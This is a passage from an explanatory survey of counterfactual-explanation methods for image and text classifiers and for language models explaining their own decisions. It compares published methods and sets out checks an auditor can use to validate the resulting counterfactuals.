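The diffusion model does not have to be retrained for a new classifier if the classifier works on the same kind of image. Because the process is random, repeated runs produce different counterfactuals. For a smile classifier, face recognition software matched 98% of DiME's counterfactuals to the original person, compared with 85% for Progressive Exaggeration. DiME's images were also much closer to real photographs on a standard measure of realism.

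DiME's main drawback is that it is slow. In a 2026 comparison on brain scans, it took 294 seconds per image, while its successors ACE and FastDiME took 21 and 16 seconds. ACE and FastDiME also try to make more specific edits. Another successor, SCE, searches for several different counterfactuals. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), SCE can separate attributes only if they occupy different parts of the picture. For example, it could separate a hat from a beard, but not skin tone from lighting.

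Following the classifier's gradient also brings back some of the adversarial problem, because denoising does not remove every meaningless pattern. When Bender and colleagues tested SCE on a classifier for blond hair, SCE often changed the decision by adding masks and textures that did not belong on a face. SCE competes with their own system, but they published randomly chosen examples from every method.

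### Editing one component at a time

A diffusion autoencoder avoids the gradient search. An encoder summarises the image as a vector, and a diffusion model generates an image from that vector, so an investigator can edit the vector and generate a new image. Moving the vector straight towards the decision boundary can change correlated attributes together. For example, if blond people in the training data are mostly women wearing makeup, a classifier may respond to all three attributes, and the edit then changes hair, sex and makeup.

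In January 2026, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, proposed DiDAE, which changes one component of the vector at a time. Bender and colleagues published a fuller version in October. It works in four steps:

1. **Encode.** An existing encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns the image into a vector z. A separate noise code stores what z leaves out, such as pose, layout and texture.
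2. **Decompose.** A dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … describes z, with a coefficient cₖ for each direction. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour.
3. **Edit.** The system changes one coefficient to a new value c′ₖ, which gives z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ.
4. **Decode and check.** The diffusion model draws an image from z′ and the stored noise code, and the investigator runs the real classifier on it.

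DiDAE decides which way to move by fitting a linear formula, P(z) = w·z + b, that approximates the classifier's score. The January version chose the step along vₖ that changed P to −P. If P is −1 and w·vₖ is 0.5, the step is 4. If w·vₖ is only 0.01, the step is 200, which could be far outside the data. The October version moves the coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, which keeps each component within its normal range, but the edited image may not reach the decision boundary.

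The final check matters because the linear formula only approximates the classifier. For a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, edits along one direction crossed the formula's boundary in 309 images. After decoding, only four of those edits both changed the classifier's decision and moved the intended component.

DiDAE is much faster than the gradient methods because it needs only one edit and one decoding per counterfactual. On the same type of processor, it produced 14 face counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 each for DiME and SCE. At those rates, an audit of 10,000 faces would take about 12 minutes with DiDAE and six days with either of the others. On microscope images of tissue, DiDAE was only about 17 times as fast as SCE.

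The evidence on quality is mixed. For the blond-hair classifier, 96.5% of SCE's counterfactuals changed the decision and also passed a check with a second classifier, compared with 58.9% of DiDAE's. Bender and colleagues give more weight to a different test, in which they retrain the faulty classifier on the counterfactuals and measure how much of its remaining error disappears. DiDAE removed 35.5% and SCE 23.4%, though SCE did better on a synthetic dataset of grey squares (90.6% against 77.0%). This second test is a useful check on the first because retraining on a meaningless texture would not help the classifier. However, it measures how well the counterfactuals repair a classifier rather than how well they explain it.

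DiDAE also depends on its dictionary of directions. If the images come with labelled attributes, the software can align directions with them. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the vectors vary most, or a larger dictionary learned by another network, and a person has to work out from the pictures what each direction means. In a classifier for railway cars, a direction that software had named "tracks" replaced the scene with a view along the railway line, often with no car in it. Because the encoder is fixed before anyone chooses a classifier to study, it may also leave out details that the classifier uses, as with the standard StyleGAN2 on retinas.

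### Generators built on a causal model

Causal image generators suit attribute-first investigations. The investigator picks a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, and regenerates the image as it would have looked with a different value. The underlying model treats an image as

x = f(pa, u)

Here pa (for "parents") is a list of attributes that influence the image, and u stands for everything else about it. To make a counterfactual, the system infers u from the real image, changes one attribute in pa, and computes f again with the same u. In causal inference these steps are called abduction, action and prediction.

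Suppose that an image is a single number, the brightness at the base of a lung, and that an effusion (fluid around the lung) adds 10 to it:

brightness = 50 + 10 · effusion + u

A patient without an effusion has a brightness of 53, so u is 3. With an effusion, the same patient would have a brightness of 63, while an average patient would have 60. The result is a picture of this patient because u stays fixed.

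For a whole X-ray, f has to be a network that runs in both directions. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built one called RadCF. An autoencoder compresses the X-ray into a code z₀. A second network, v, learns how to move between such codes and random noise z₁ along the line z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁, by minimising

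‖v(z_t, t, pa) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

Following v from the code to the noise, with the patient's actual attributes in pa, gives u. Changing one attribute in pa and then following v back from u gives the code of the counterfactual image, which the autoencoder turns into an X-ray.

Training such a model normally takes many labelled images. Xing and colleagues adapted a generator from one X-ray collection to another. They trained 24 million new parameters in the second network, instead of all 766 million, and adjusted the 84-million-parameter autoencoder. Using 5% of the new collection, the adapted model successfully changed the apparent direction of the X-ray beam in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

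Off-target changes remain a problem, and reducing them can weaken the intended change. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to predict the attributes of the generated X-rays. When they added or removed an effusion, an older type of generator, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, produced the intended effusion status in 99% of images but preserved the patient's sex in only 77%. A diffusion model preserved sex in 98% but produced the intended effusion status in just 34%. RadCF was in between, at 97% for sex and 66% for effusion. When RadCF changed the beam direction, the predicted effusion status matched the original in only 73% of images. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the attribute classifiers. Even so, an auditor who changes the beam direction to test an effusion detector cannot assume that this change caused every changed decision.

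Editing with text prompts is simpler but gives less control. When Xing and colleagues used SDXL, a general image generator, to change the effusion, it kept the patient's sex in only 68% of 1,000 X-rays.

Like other attribute-first methods, a causal generator cannot reveal an unexpected attribute. It also assumes that no unlisted factor influences both the attributes and the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real medical data probably violate this assumption, but they found the generated images useful for exposing a shortcut they had planted in a classifier.

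### Counterfactuals without a generator

In September 2026, David Kelly, Tom Yaacov and colleagues argued in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that generators are the wrong tool for an audit because they explain one black box with another. A change in the image could reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about normal images, or an artifact of the search.

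The method first uses a program called ReX to analyse images that the classifier labels as diseased. ReX covers parts of each image with a blank value, checks whether the label stays the same, and then divides the important parts further. This identifies a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the diagnosis. ReX can also require that removing those pixels changes the label.

To make a counterfactual for an image labelled healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and takes the values of its important pixels. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image and shifts the pixels inside it towards those values, one step at a time, until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, it enlarges the rectangle. It can then smooth the edges. The method needs only the classifier's outputs and a set of reference images, and it gives the same result every time.

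Kelly and colleagues compared their method with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. Under a fairly tight limit on visual change (an LPIPS distance of 0.25), the version of their method that requires both properties changed the label of 85% of the brain scans, more than either generator. On the skin photographs, this version did best under tight limits, but both generators succeeded more often than it did when larger changes were allowed. The GAN's counterfactuals were also far more alike than the original images. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned to apply one standard transformation, but add that a shortcut in the classifier may have increased the similarity. An auditor who had only the GAN's images could not separate the two causes, which supports their objection.

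Counterfactuals from generators are still valid despite this objection. If the real classifier changes its decision on the altered image, something in the alteration caused the change, whichever network generated the image. The generator affects which counterfactuals an investigator gets and what irrelevant changes come with them. She can check for this influence by repeating the work with a different generator, or by making the suspected change with ordinary software, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the pink tint.

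The results of Kelly and colleagues' method also depend on the reference images, the blank value, the shape of the rectangle and the measure of similarity, none of which has anything to do with the classifier. The method alters only one region, so it is poorly suited to attributes of the whole picture, such as lighting. The altered patch may also be unlike anything the classifier receives in practice, a problem that a generator helps to avoid. The two approaches therefore work better as checks on each other. The patch shows how small a change in one place is enough to change the classifier's output, and the generator can suggest a recognisable attribute to test.

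### Counterfactuals without the classifier

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (August 2026), He and Gori point out that a method guided by a classifier may reproduce the classifier's biases, including its shortcuts, instead of realistic differences between healthy and diseased images. Their method does not use a classifier.

The method starts with two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder maps each image to a StyleGAN2 code w, and further networks split w into a common part c and a distinctive part s, so that w ≈ c + s. Two additional losses keep the parts separate. One penalises the system if a discriminator can identify from c which set the image came from, and the other if a second network can predict s from c. To make a counterfactual, the system keeps an image's common part and replaces its distinctive part with one from the other set. In the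 tumour example, only the scans with tumours have a distinctive part, so the system adds or removes that part.

He and Gori then ran a separately trained classifier on the edited scans. It changed its decision for 95% of the scans with an added tumour and 91% of those with a tumour removed. Each image took 0.25 seconds to generate, compared with 294 seconds for DiME in their tests.

These pictures show how two datasets differ, so they are evidence about the data, not about a model. If most of the tumour scans came from one hospital's scanner, that scanner's contrast would probably end up in the distinctive part too. It would then appear in the counterfactuals for every classifier, including one that ignored contrast. An auditor is looking for the biases that He and Gori want to avoid. Their method can still help her by showing which correlations are in the data, and she can then test whether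 the classifier learned them. He and Gori add that the method cannot identify causes without strong assumptions.

### Choosing a method

An auditor who doesn't know which attributes matter can begin with StylEx or DiDAE, which produce separate changes without a list of candidate attributes. Once she suspects a particular attribute, she can use a causal generator to change it if labelled images are available. If she can only submit images and read the results, she can't train StylEx or use DiME's guidance, because both need the classifier's gradients.

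| Method | Access to the classifier | Data and computing | Control over single attributes | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Scores and gradients in training | A new GAN for each classifier | None; attributes change together | Adds attributes that only accompany the score |
| StylEx | Scores and gradients in training | A new GAN for each classifier, then a search | One style coordinate at a time | Needs many coordinates when classes differ greatly |
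| DiME and other gradient-guided methods | Scores and gradients for every image | One diffusion model per kind of image; often many seconds or minutes per picture | Limited | Textures that change the decision but mean nothing to a viewer |
| DiDAE | Scores | An encoder, dictionary and decoder per kind of image; often under a second per picture | One dictionary direction at a time | Directions with no clear meaning, or a redrawn scene |
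| Causal generator | None to make the image; scores to test it | Images with labelled attributes | By name, for listed attributes | Off-target changes; misses unlisted attributes |
| Pixel values from other images | Outputs, with repeated queries | Reference images; no training | Choice of region, not attribute | Unrealistic patches; misses changes to the whole image |
| Contrast between datasets | None | Two sets of images and a GAN | None; swaps all the differences together | Shows differences that the classifier ignores |

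## Counterfactuals for text classifiers and language models

An investigator can raise an income by a dollar or brighten a pixel by one shade, but can't change "dull" to "engaging" in small steps. Text classifiers convert each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which way to shift those numbers to change the prediction, but the shifted list rarely corresponds to a real word. The search therefore has to try actual words, and there are too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 230-word film review has about 11.5 million variants that differ in one word and more than 60 trillion that differ in two.

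A single edit can change several attributes at once. Replacing "my husband" with "my wife" in a restaurant review changes the sex of the person mentioned, and a classifier may also respond to what the new word suggests about the writer.

Text has no natural measure of distance either. The usual choice, edit distance, counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Adding "not" to "the food was good" counts as one change but reverses the meaning, while rewording it as "I enjoyed my meal" counts as four and hardly changes the meaning. Another common measure uses a trained network to turn each text into a vector and compares the vectors' directions. This works better for paraphrases, but it depends on what that network has learned.

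### Replacing masked words until the label flips

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use the classifier's gradient to decide which words to change and a language model to decide what to put there. MiCE works in three steps:

1. **Train an editor.** The software masks 20% to 55% of the words in a text, choosing those with the largest gradients. A language model called T5 learns to restore them from the remaining words and the label.
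2. **Refill with the opposite label.** For a new text, the software masks influential words again, gives the editor the label that the investigator wants to see, and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. **Search.** The classifier scores every version. The software tries four masking percentages, looking for the lowest that works, and carries the three best versions into the next round. It stops when the label changes or after three rounds.

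After the first round, each round takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 runs of the classifier. One film review takes about 15 seconds.

MiCE's edits changed the label of every film review in the test and, on average, about 17% of the words. Without the training in step 1, they changed 36% of the words. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the label. People had also rewritten 76 of the reviews to reverse the opinion. MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed, so the same review can have several quite different counterfactuals.

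The classifier labelled one review in the test positive. The review praises the story, the characters and the acting, calls the film "fun" and "stylized", and ends with the score 7/10. MiCE changed only the score, to 4/10, and the label changed to negative, so the classifier's output must depend on the score, at least for this review. The edit doesn't show that the classifier ignores the praise, which might still matter in a review with no score. An investigator could test this by deleting the score and then rewriting the praise. A written score is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but a classifier that relies on it may do badly on reviews without one.

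Ross and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. Relative to how often each word occurs in the reviews, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" most often in edits towards a negative label, and "4/10" most often in edits towards a positive label. These counts are weaker evidence than the single edit because MiCE's editor was trained on the same labelled reviews as the classifier. It may therefore change a review's score whenever it is given a new target label, even if the classifier's prediction would flip without that change.

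### Choosing the kind of edit

MiCE accepts any edit that changes the label. An investigator who already suspects a particular weakness, such as misreading negation, needs to choose the kind of edit. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, a generator that allows this, by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each pair has a code for the main difference between the two sentences, such as negation, a changed quantity or an inserted phrase. The investigator supplies a sentence and a code, and can add blanks to mark where the change should go.

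Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice on a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or is neutral. The first sentence was "A woman is holding a baby by a window". The classifier correctly rated both "This woman is looking out the window" and the version with "is not looking" as neutral. It rated the versions with "isn't looking" and "No woman is looking" as contradictions, although the first sentence does not specify where anyone is looking. Wu and colleagues also generated negated versions of 895 neutral pairs. Replacing a word like "the" or "a" with "no" changed the answer to contradiction in 92.8% of cases, compared with about 43% for "not" or "n't". Some of the new answers may be right, since negation can create a real contradiction, but the gap between the two forms suggests that the classifier responds to the word "no" itself.

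The classifier only filters Polyjuice's sentences after they are written. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore questions whether the method's explanations are properly grounded in the model. In an audit, this separation is partly an advantage, because the investigator also keeps the edits that left the label unchanged, which she needs to calculate a rate such as 92.8%.

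Polyjuice can also find edits that people would not think of. A classifier for duplicate questions was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were the same. Replacing "friend" with "woman" in one of them reversed the decision, although SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had given "friend" little weight. Thirteen graduate students studied this classifier using SHAP and their own edits, then predicted its answers to counterfactuals that Polyjuice had picked as surprising. They were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

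### Rewriting by a large language model

Large language models can rewrite text on instruction without special training, so an investigator can give one a text and a target label and ask for a minimal edit. A single attempt often fails because the rewriting model has no information about how the classifier responds. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) runs the classifier on each attempt and returns failures to the language model with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own criticism of its edit. The process stops at the first success because further editing can undo it.

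Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriter and BERT, a smaller and older language model, as the classifier. When the classifier sorted news articles into four topics, a single attempt changed the label 42% of the time, and iFlip with written criticism changed it 90% of the time. But the average similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. For film reviews, a single attempt changed 92% of the labels and iFlip changed nearly all of them, with no loss of similarity. A few words can reverse a review's opinion, but moving an article from sport to business means replacing most of its content.

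Texts rewritten on instruction are usually fluent, so unintended changes are easy to miss. For example, a rewrite that makes a review negative may also make it shorter or more formal. Researchers have had to correct for this problem when giving rewrites to a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them.

### Human edits as a standard

In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different and everything else the same. Each edit changed the review's treatment of the food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or absent. Five workers then labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most of the labels matched the intended change. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

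With such pairs, anyone can measure the effect of a concept C on a classifier N directly. If x is the review in which C has the value c, and x′ is the edited review in which it has the value c′, the effect is

N(x′) − N(x)

Averaging over many pairs gives the learned association for reviews of this kind. The table shows the average change, in stars, in people's ratings and in a BERT classifier's ratings when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

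| Aspect | People's ratings | Classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the classifier has captured the real effects. The four aspects rank in the same order for the classifier as for people, but the classifier reacts more strongly to service and ambiance than people do. This may be because diners who complain about the service often complain about other things too, so the classifier may have learned to associate bad service with a bad visit.

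CEBaB's main purpose is to test methods that estimate these effects without an edited review. Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline that substitutes a different real review for the edited one. For example, if a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, the baseline estimates the effect of bad food by finding another review with bad food, good decor and rude service, and taking the difference between the classifier's scores for the two reviews. The baseline was the best overall at predicting the direction and size of the true effects. Only two of the published methods, INLP and S-Learner, were among the best on any measure. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline uses predicted labels for all four aspects and most of the other methods do not.

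Explanations based on edits by language models also do well on CEBaB. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, attributes this to people and language models both making small changes to the text, which means CEBaB mostly measures how well a model copies human editing. *LIBERTy* generates texts from a known causal process and changes the concept inside that process. Edits by language models do much worse against this standard. The objection is strong if the claim is about what a diner would have written after a bad meal, since that diner might also have been less forgiving of the waiter. It matters less if the claim is that a classifier gives the edited review fewer stars, because anyone can check this by running the classifier.

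### Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

Sometimes the language model is itself the classifier. A doctor could ask it whether a patient is at high risk of heart disease, and then ask what would have to be different for the answer to be low risk. The model's reply is a self-generated counterfactual. It needs no search software, but the doctor still has to check that it is valid in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result.

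Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three tasks small enough to map the whole decision boundary:

- **Income:** whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (80 × 24 = 1,920 cases).
- **House prices:** whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 cases).
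- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 cases).

The researchers described every case to each model in words and recorded its answer. The answers didn't need to be correct, because the aim was to find the model's own decision boundary. The researchers then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would change. Every possible revision was already among the recorded cases, so they could check whether a revision worked by looking up the answer the model had given to that case in a fresh context.

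The distance measure was Gower distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results, so no two cases can be more than 1 apart. For a house described by four features, adding one bedroom when the range of bedrooms is 4 gives a distance of (1/4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.0625. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original case minus that of the nearest valid counterfactual, so a minimal counterfactual has an excess distance of 0.

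One version of the request was for any revision that would change the answer. The other was for the smallest such revision, and it included instructions for calculating the distance. The table shows how much larger than necessary the valid revisions were under the first version, and how often the revisions were valid under the second.

| Model | Simple request, mean excess distance: income | Houses | Heart | Minimal request, valid: income | Houses | Heart |
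|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| o3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 32% |

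Answers to the simple request were nearly always valid. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% on all three tasks, and the lowest figure for any model was 78%. But the answers went far past the boundary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house available (10,000 square feet, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), which reveals almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

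With the minimal request, average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income task, and was about 20% for house prices and 27% for heart disease. The valid answers lay close to the boundary. For o3, their mean excess distance was 0.01 on house prices and 0.02 on both income and heart disease. Across all models and tasks, the share of answers that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%.

### What limits the models

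Mayne and colleagues examined three possible explanations for the failures. One was that the boundary moves when the question is reworded. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, and its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50.

Another possible explanation was that the models cannot calculate the distance between houses. Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and asked which of four others was closest to it. The models without extended reasoning chose correctly 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may account for some of their failures. But the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% or better and o3 scored 100%, yet they still failed at the main task.

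The remaining explanation was that the models do not predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices. The model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never about what it would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training does not push models to learn how they would respond in another conversation. However, 30 traces from one model are weak evidence, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

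The trade-off also appeared with other distance measures, 20 rewordings of each request and more random sampling. However, the scoring is strict for the minimal request, because a revision that stops one step short of the boundary counts as invalid, just like one that stops far away. Excess distance is measured only for valid answers. The results therefore show that these models cannot locate their boundary precisely, but not how far off they are when they fall short.

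### Evidence from 2026

All seven models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), uses models that are no newer. It asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs like those in the Polyjuice example. The smallest models' edits changed the models' own answers in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and model family, and the largest models' edits did so in 87% to 94%. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

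The largest models' rates are far higher than any that Mayne and colleagues found for the minimal request, probably because the two studies measured small changes differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness to the original text, not to the boundary. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but can move a review well past the boundary, so their models may have been overshooting too. Asking the model to name the decisive words before editing them can make a counterfactual look more convincing without making it better evidence about the model. When Kalyvas and colleagues tried this, the edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but not reliably more valid.

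Research on other kinds of self-prediction gives little reason to think newer models have solved the problem. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in when a user pushes back. Even when the models could see the exact test items, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and the most advanced models showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

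Training may help models predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training produced narrow gains and also altered the behaviour being predicted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Would this change your answer?* They trained models on the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits, and the models also got better at predicting the effects of edits in settings outside the training data.

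### When to search from outside and when to ask

An investigator who can query a model has little reason to rely on its predictions about itself because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, she can edit the input and see how the output changes. Their system, CHIVE, does this automatically. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses when explaining a script with a function randomNum(max, min). When a second language model, acting as investigator, renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by letting a model query a copy of itself that has not seen the biasing information.

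Asking the model is more useful for finding edits to test. Free text has too many variants to search blindly, and a large model may suggest changing an attribute the investigator had not considered. She should test each suggestion in a fresh context and then undo the changes one at a time, as with DiCE's counterfactuals for tables.

A counterfactual that changes the input more than necessary can still save work, because the decision must switch somewhere between the original and any valid counterfactual. Suppose a model values a house of 2,000 square feet at less than $1.5 million, and it gives a valid counterfactual that changes only the area, to 10,000 square feet. The investigator can locate a point where the decision switches to within 500 square feet using four queries, by testing 6,000 first and then halving the remaining interval each time.

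## Checking that a counterfactual is usable evidence

Any of the methods described so far can produce a misleading counterfactual. The classifier may not change its decision, some of the visible changes may have no effect on it, or some may be artifacts of the generator. An investigator can catch most of these faults with a few checks, starting with the easiest.

### Running the classifier again

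The investigator feeds the counterfactual to the real classifier and confirms that the decision changes. She should test the saved file, because saving an image usually rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels, which can undo a very small edit.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, altered photographs of the retina for a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One setting controls how close the altered picture stays to the original. At the strictest setting, 27% of attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy left the classifier's decision unchanged, compared with 4% of attempts to make a healthy eye look diseased. At the loosest setting they measured, the figures were 6% and 0%. An investigator should report these failures. Traces of lesions mostly remained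 in the severe cases, so the successes alone may overrepresent mild cases.

The check also has to test the kind of prediction the classifier makes in actual use. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz et al., 2026) studied classifiers that combine many small tiles from a tissue slide into one prediction per patient. For lung cancer, at one edit strength, the classifier gave 98.8% of the altered tiles the opposite label. But it labeled each tile as if it had no others from that patient, so the patient's prediction might not change.

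### Undoing the changes one at a time

A valid counterfactual can include changes that don't affect the prediction. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two versions of a loan application that would both be approved and differ only in the applicant's sex. If the bank shows the applicant the version with her sex changed, she will think her sex mattered, even though the model doesn't use it. The investigator can catch such changes by undoing each one separately and checking whether the prediction stays the same, as with DiCE's counterfactuals.

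The investigator should check the score as well as the decision. Suppose a counterfactual for the loan applicant raises her income from 30 to 40 and her savings from 4 to 8, and also changes her home state. Her score rises from −0.4 to 0.4. Restoring the home state leaves the score at 0.4, so that change has no effect on it. Restoring either income or savings lowers the score to 0, which is still enough for approval. An investigator who looked only at decisions would therefore conclude that none of the three changes mattered. If she can't get scores, she has to undo changes in combination to discover that restoring both income and savings brings back the refusal.

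In images, the changes are harder to separate. Žigutytė and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, responded to the structure of the tissue or to the colour of the stain. For each original and its counterfactual, they made two hybrids, one with only the new stain and one with only the new tissue structure. If s is the classifier's score for the target class, the stain's share of the change is

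½ [s(new stain only) − s(original)] + ½ [s(counterfactual) − s(new structure only)]

The stain's share of the change in score is the average of the effects of changing the stain before the structure and after it. The structure's share is calculated the same way, and the two shares add up to the total change. Across 108 patients, edits towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. The median share was 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for stain. These figures are approximate because the software that transfers stain colours may not separate them perfectly from the tissue.

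### Pockets without training examples

A counterfactual can pass both checks and still fall where the classifier had no relevant training examples. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) shows how a random forest can create a small pocket of one class deep inside a region of another, with no training examples of the pocket's class in it. A counterfactual found in such a pocket reflects a quirk of the model.

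"The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability: Unjustified Counterfactual Explanations" (Laugel et al., 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the counterfactual's class without crossing the decision boundary. To look for unjustified ones, the paper's method samples many points around an input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. It keeps the points that the classifier assigns to that other class and clusters those that lie close together. If a cluster contains no training example, the method samples farther out until the cluster reaches one or stops growing. A cluster that stops growing without reaching one is an isolated pocket, and counterfactuals inside it are unjustified.

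Between 29% and 81% of inputs had such a pocket nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The highest figure was for a random forest trained on records of reoffending, where pockets made up on average 27% of the nearby points with the other label. The loan model has no pockets, because a straight line between any two approved applicants never leaves the approval side. Laugel and colleagues tested three search methods, including their own Growing Spheres, on the inputs most at risk, and between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified.

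A plausibility score can miss this fault, because a pocket surrounded by real examples of the other class contains inputs that are ordinary except for their label. An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, and it may reveal a defect if real inputs can fall into the pocket. But it is poor evidence of a learned association, because the classifier may not respond the same way outside the pocket.

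The test also has limits. It needs the training data and works only with a small number of features. A path can also run a long way through regions without data. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples counted as justified, so adversarial examples need a separate check.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks both look for a nearby input that gets a different decision. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider the results formally equivalent. They think the difference is that people can interpret a change in income but not a change in thousands of pixel values.

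Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits, for example, would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A search could still turn a 3 into the most similar picture that the classifier labels 9, but that picture really would be a 9. Freiesleben also argues that a counterfactual must be the closest input that gets a different decision, while an adversarial example can be slightly farther away.

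Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the algorithms. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest straight-line step that brings the score to a target s is

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

The DeepFool attack takes the step −f(x) · w / ‖w‖², which is identical when s = 0. For the loan applicant, both formulas give the same mix of extra income and savings as the squared distance did.

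Pawelczyk and colleagues measured on real data whether attack algorithms and counterfactual explanation algorithms ranked the features in the same order by how much they changed them. For a neural network that predicts income, the rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.98 between methods of the same family (those that follow gradients, or those that search with a generator) and 0.63 to 0.74 between methods of different families. The researchers ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation.

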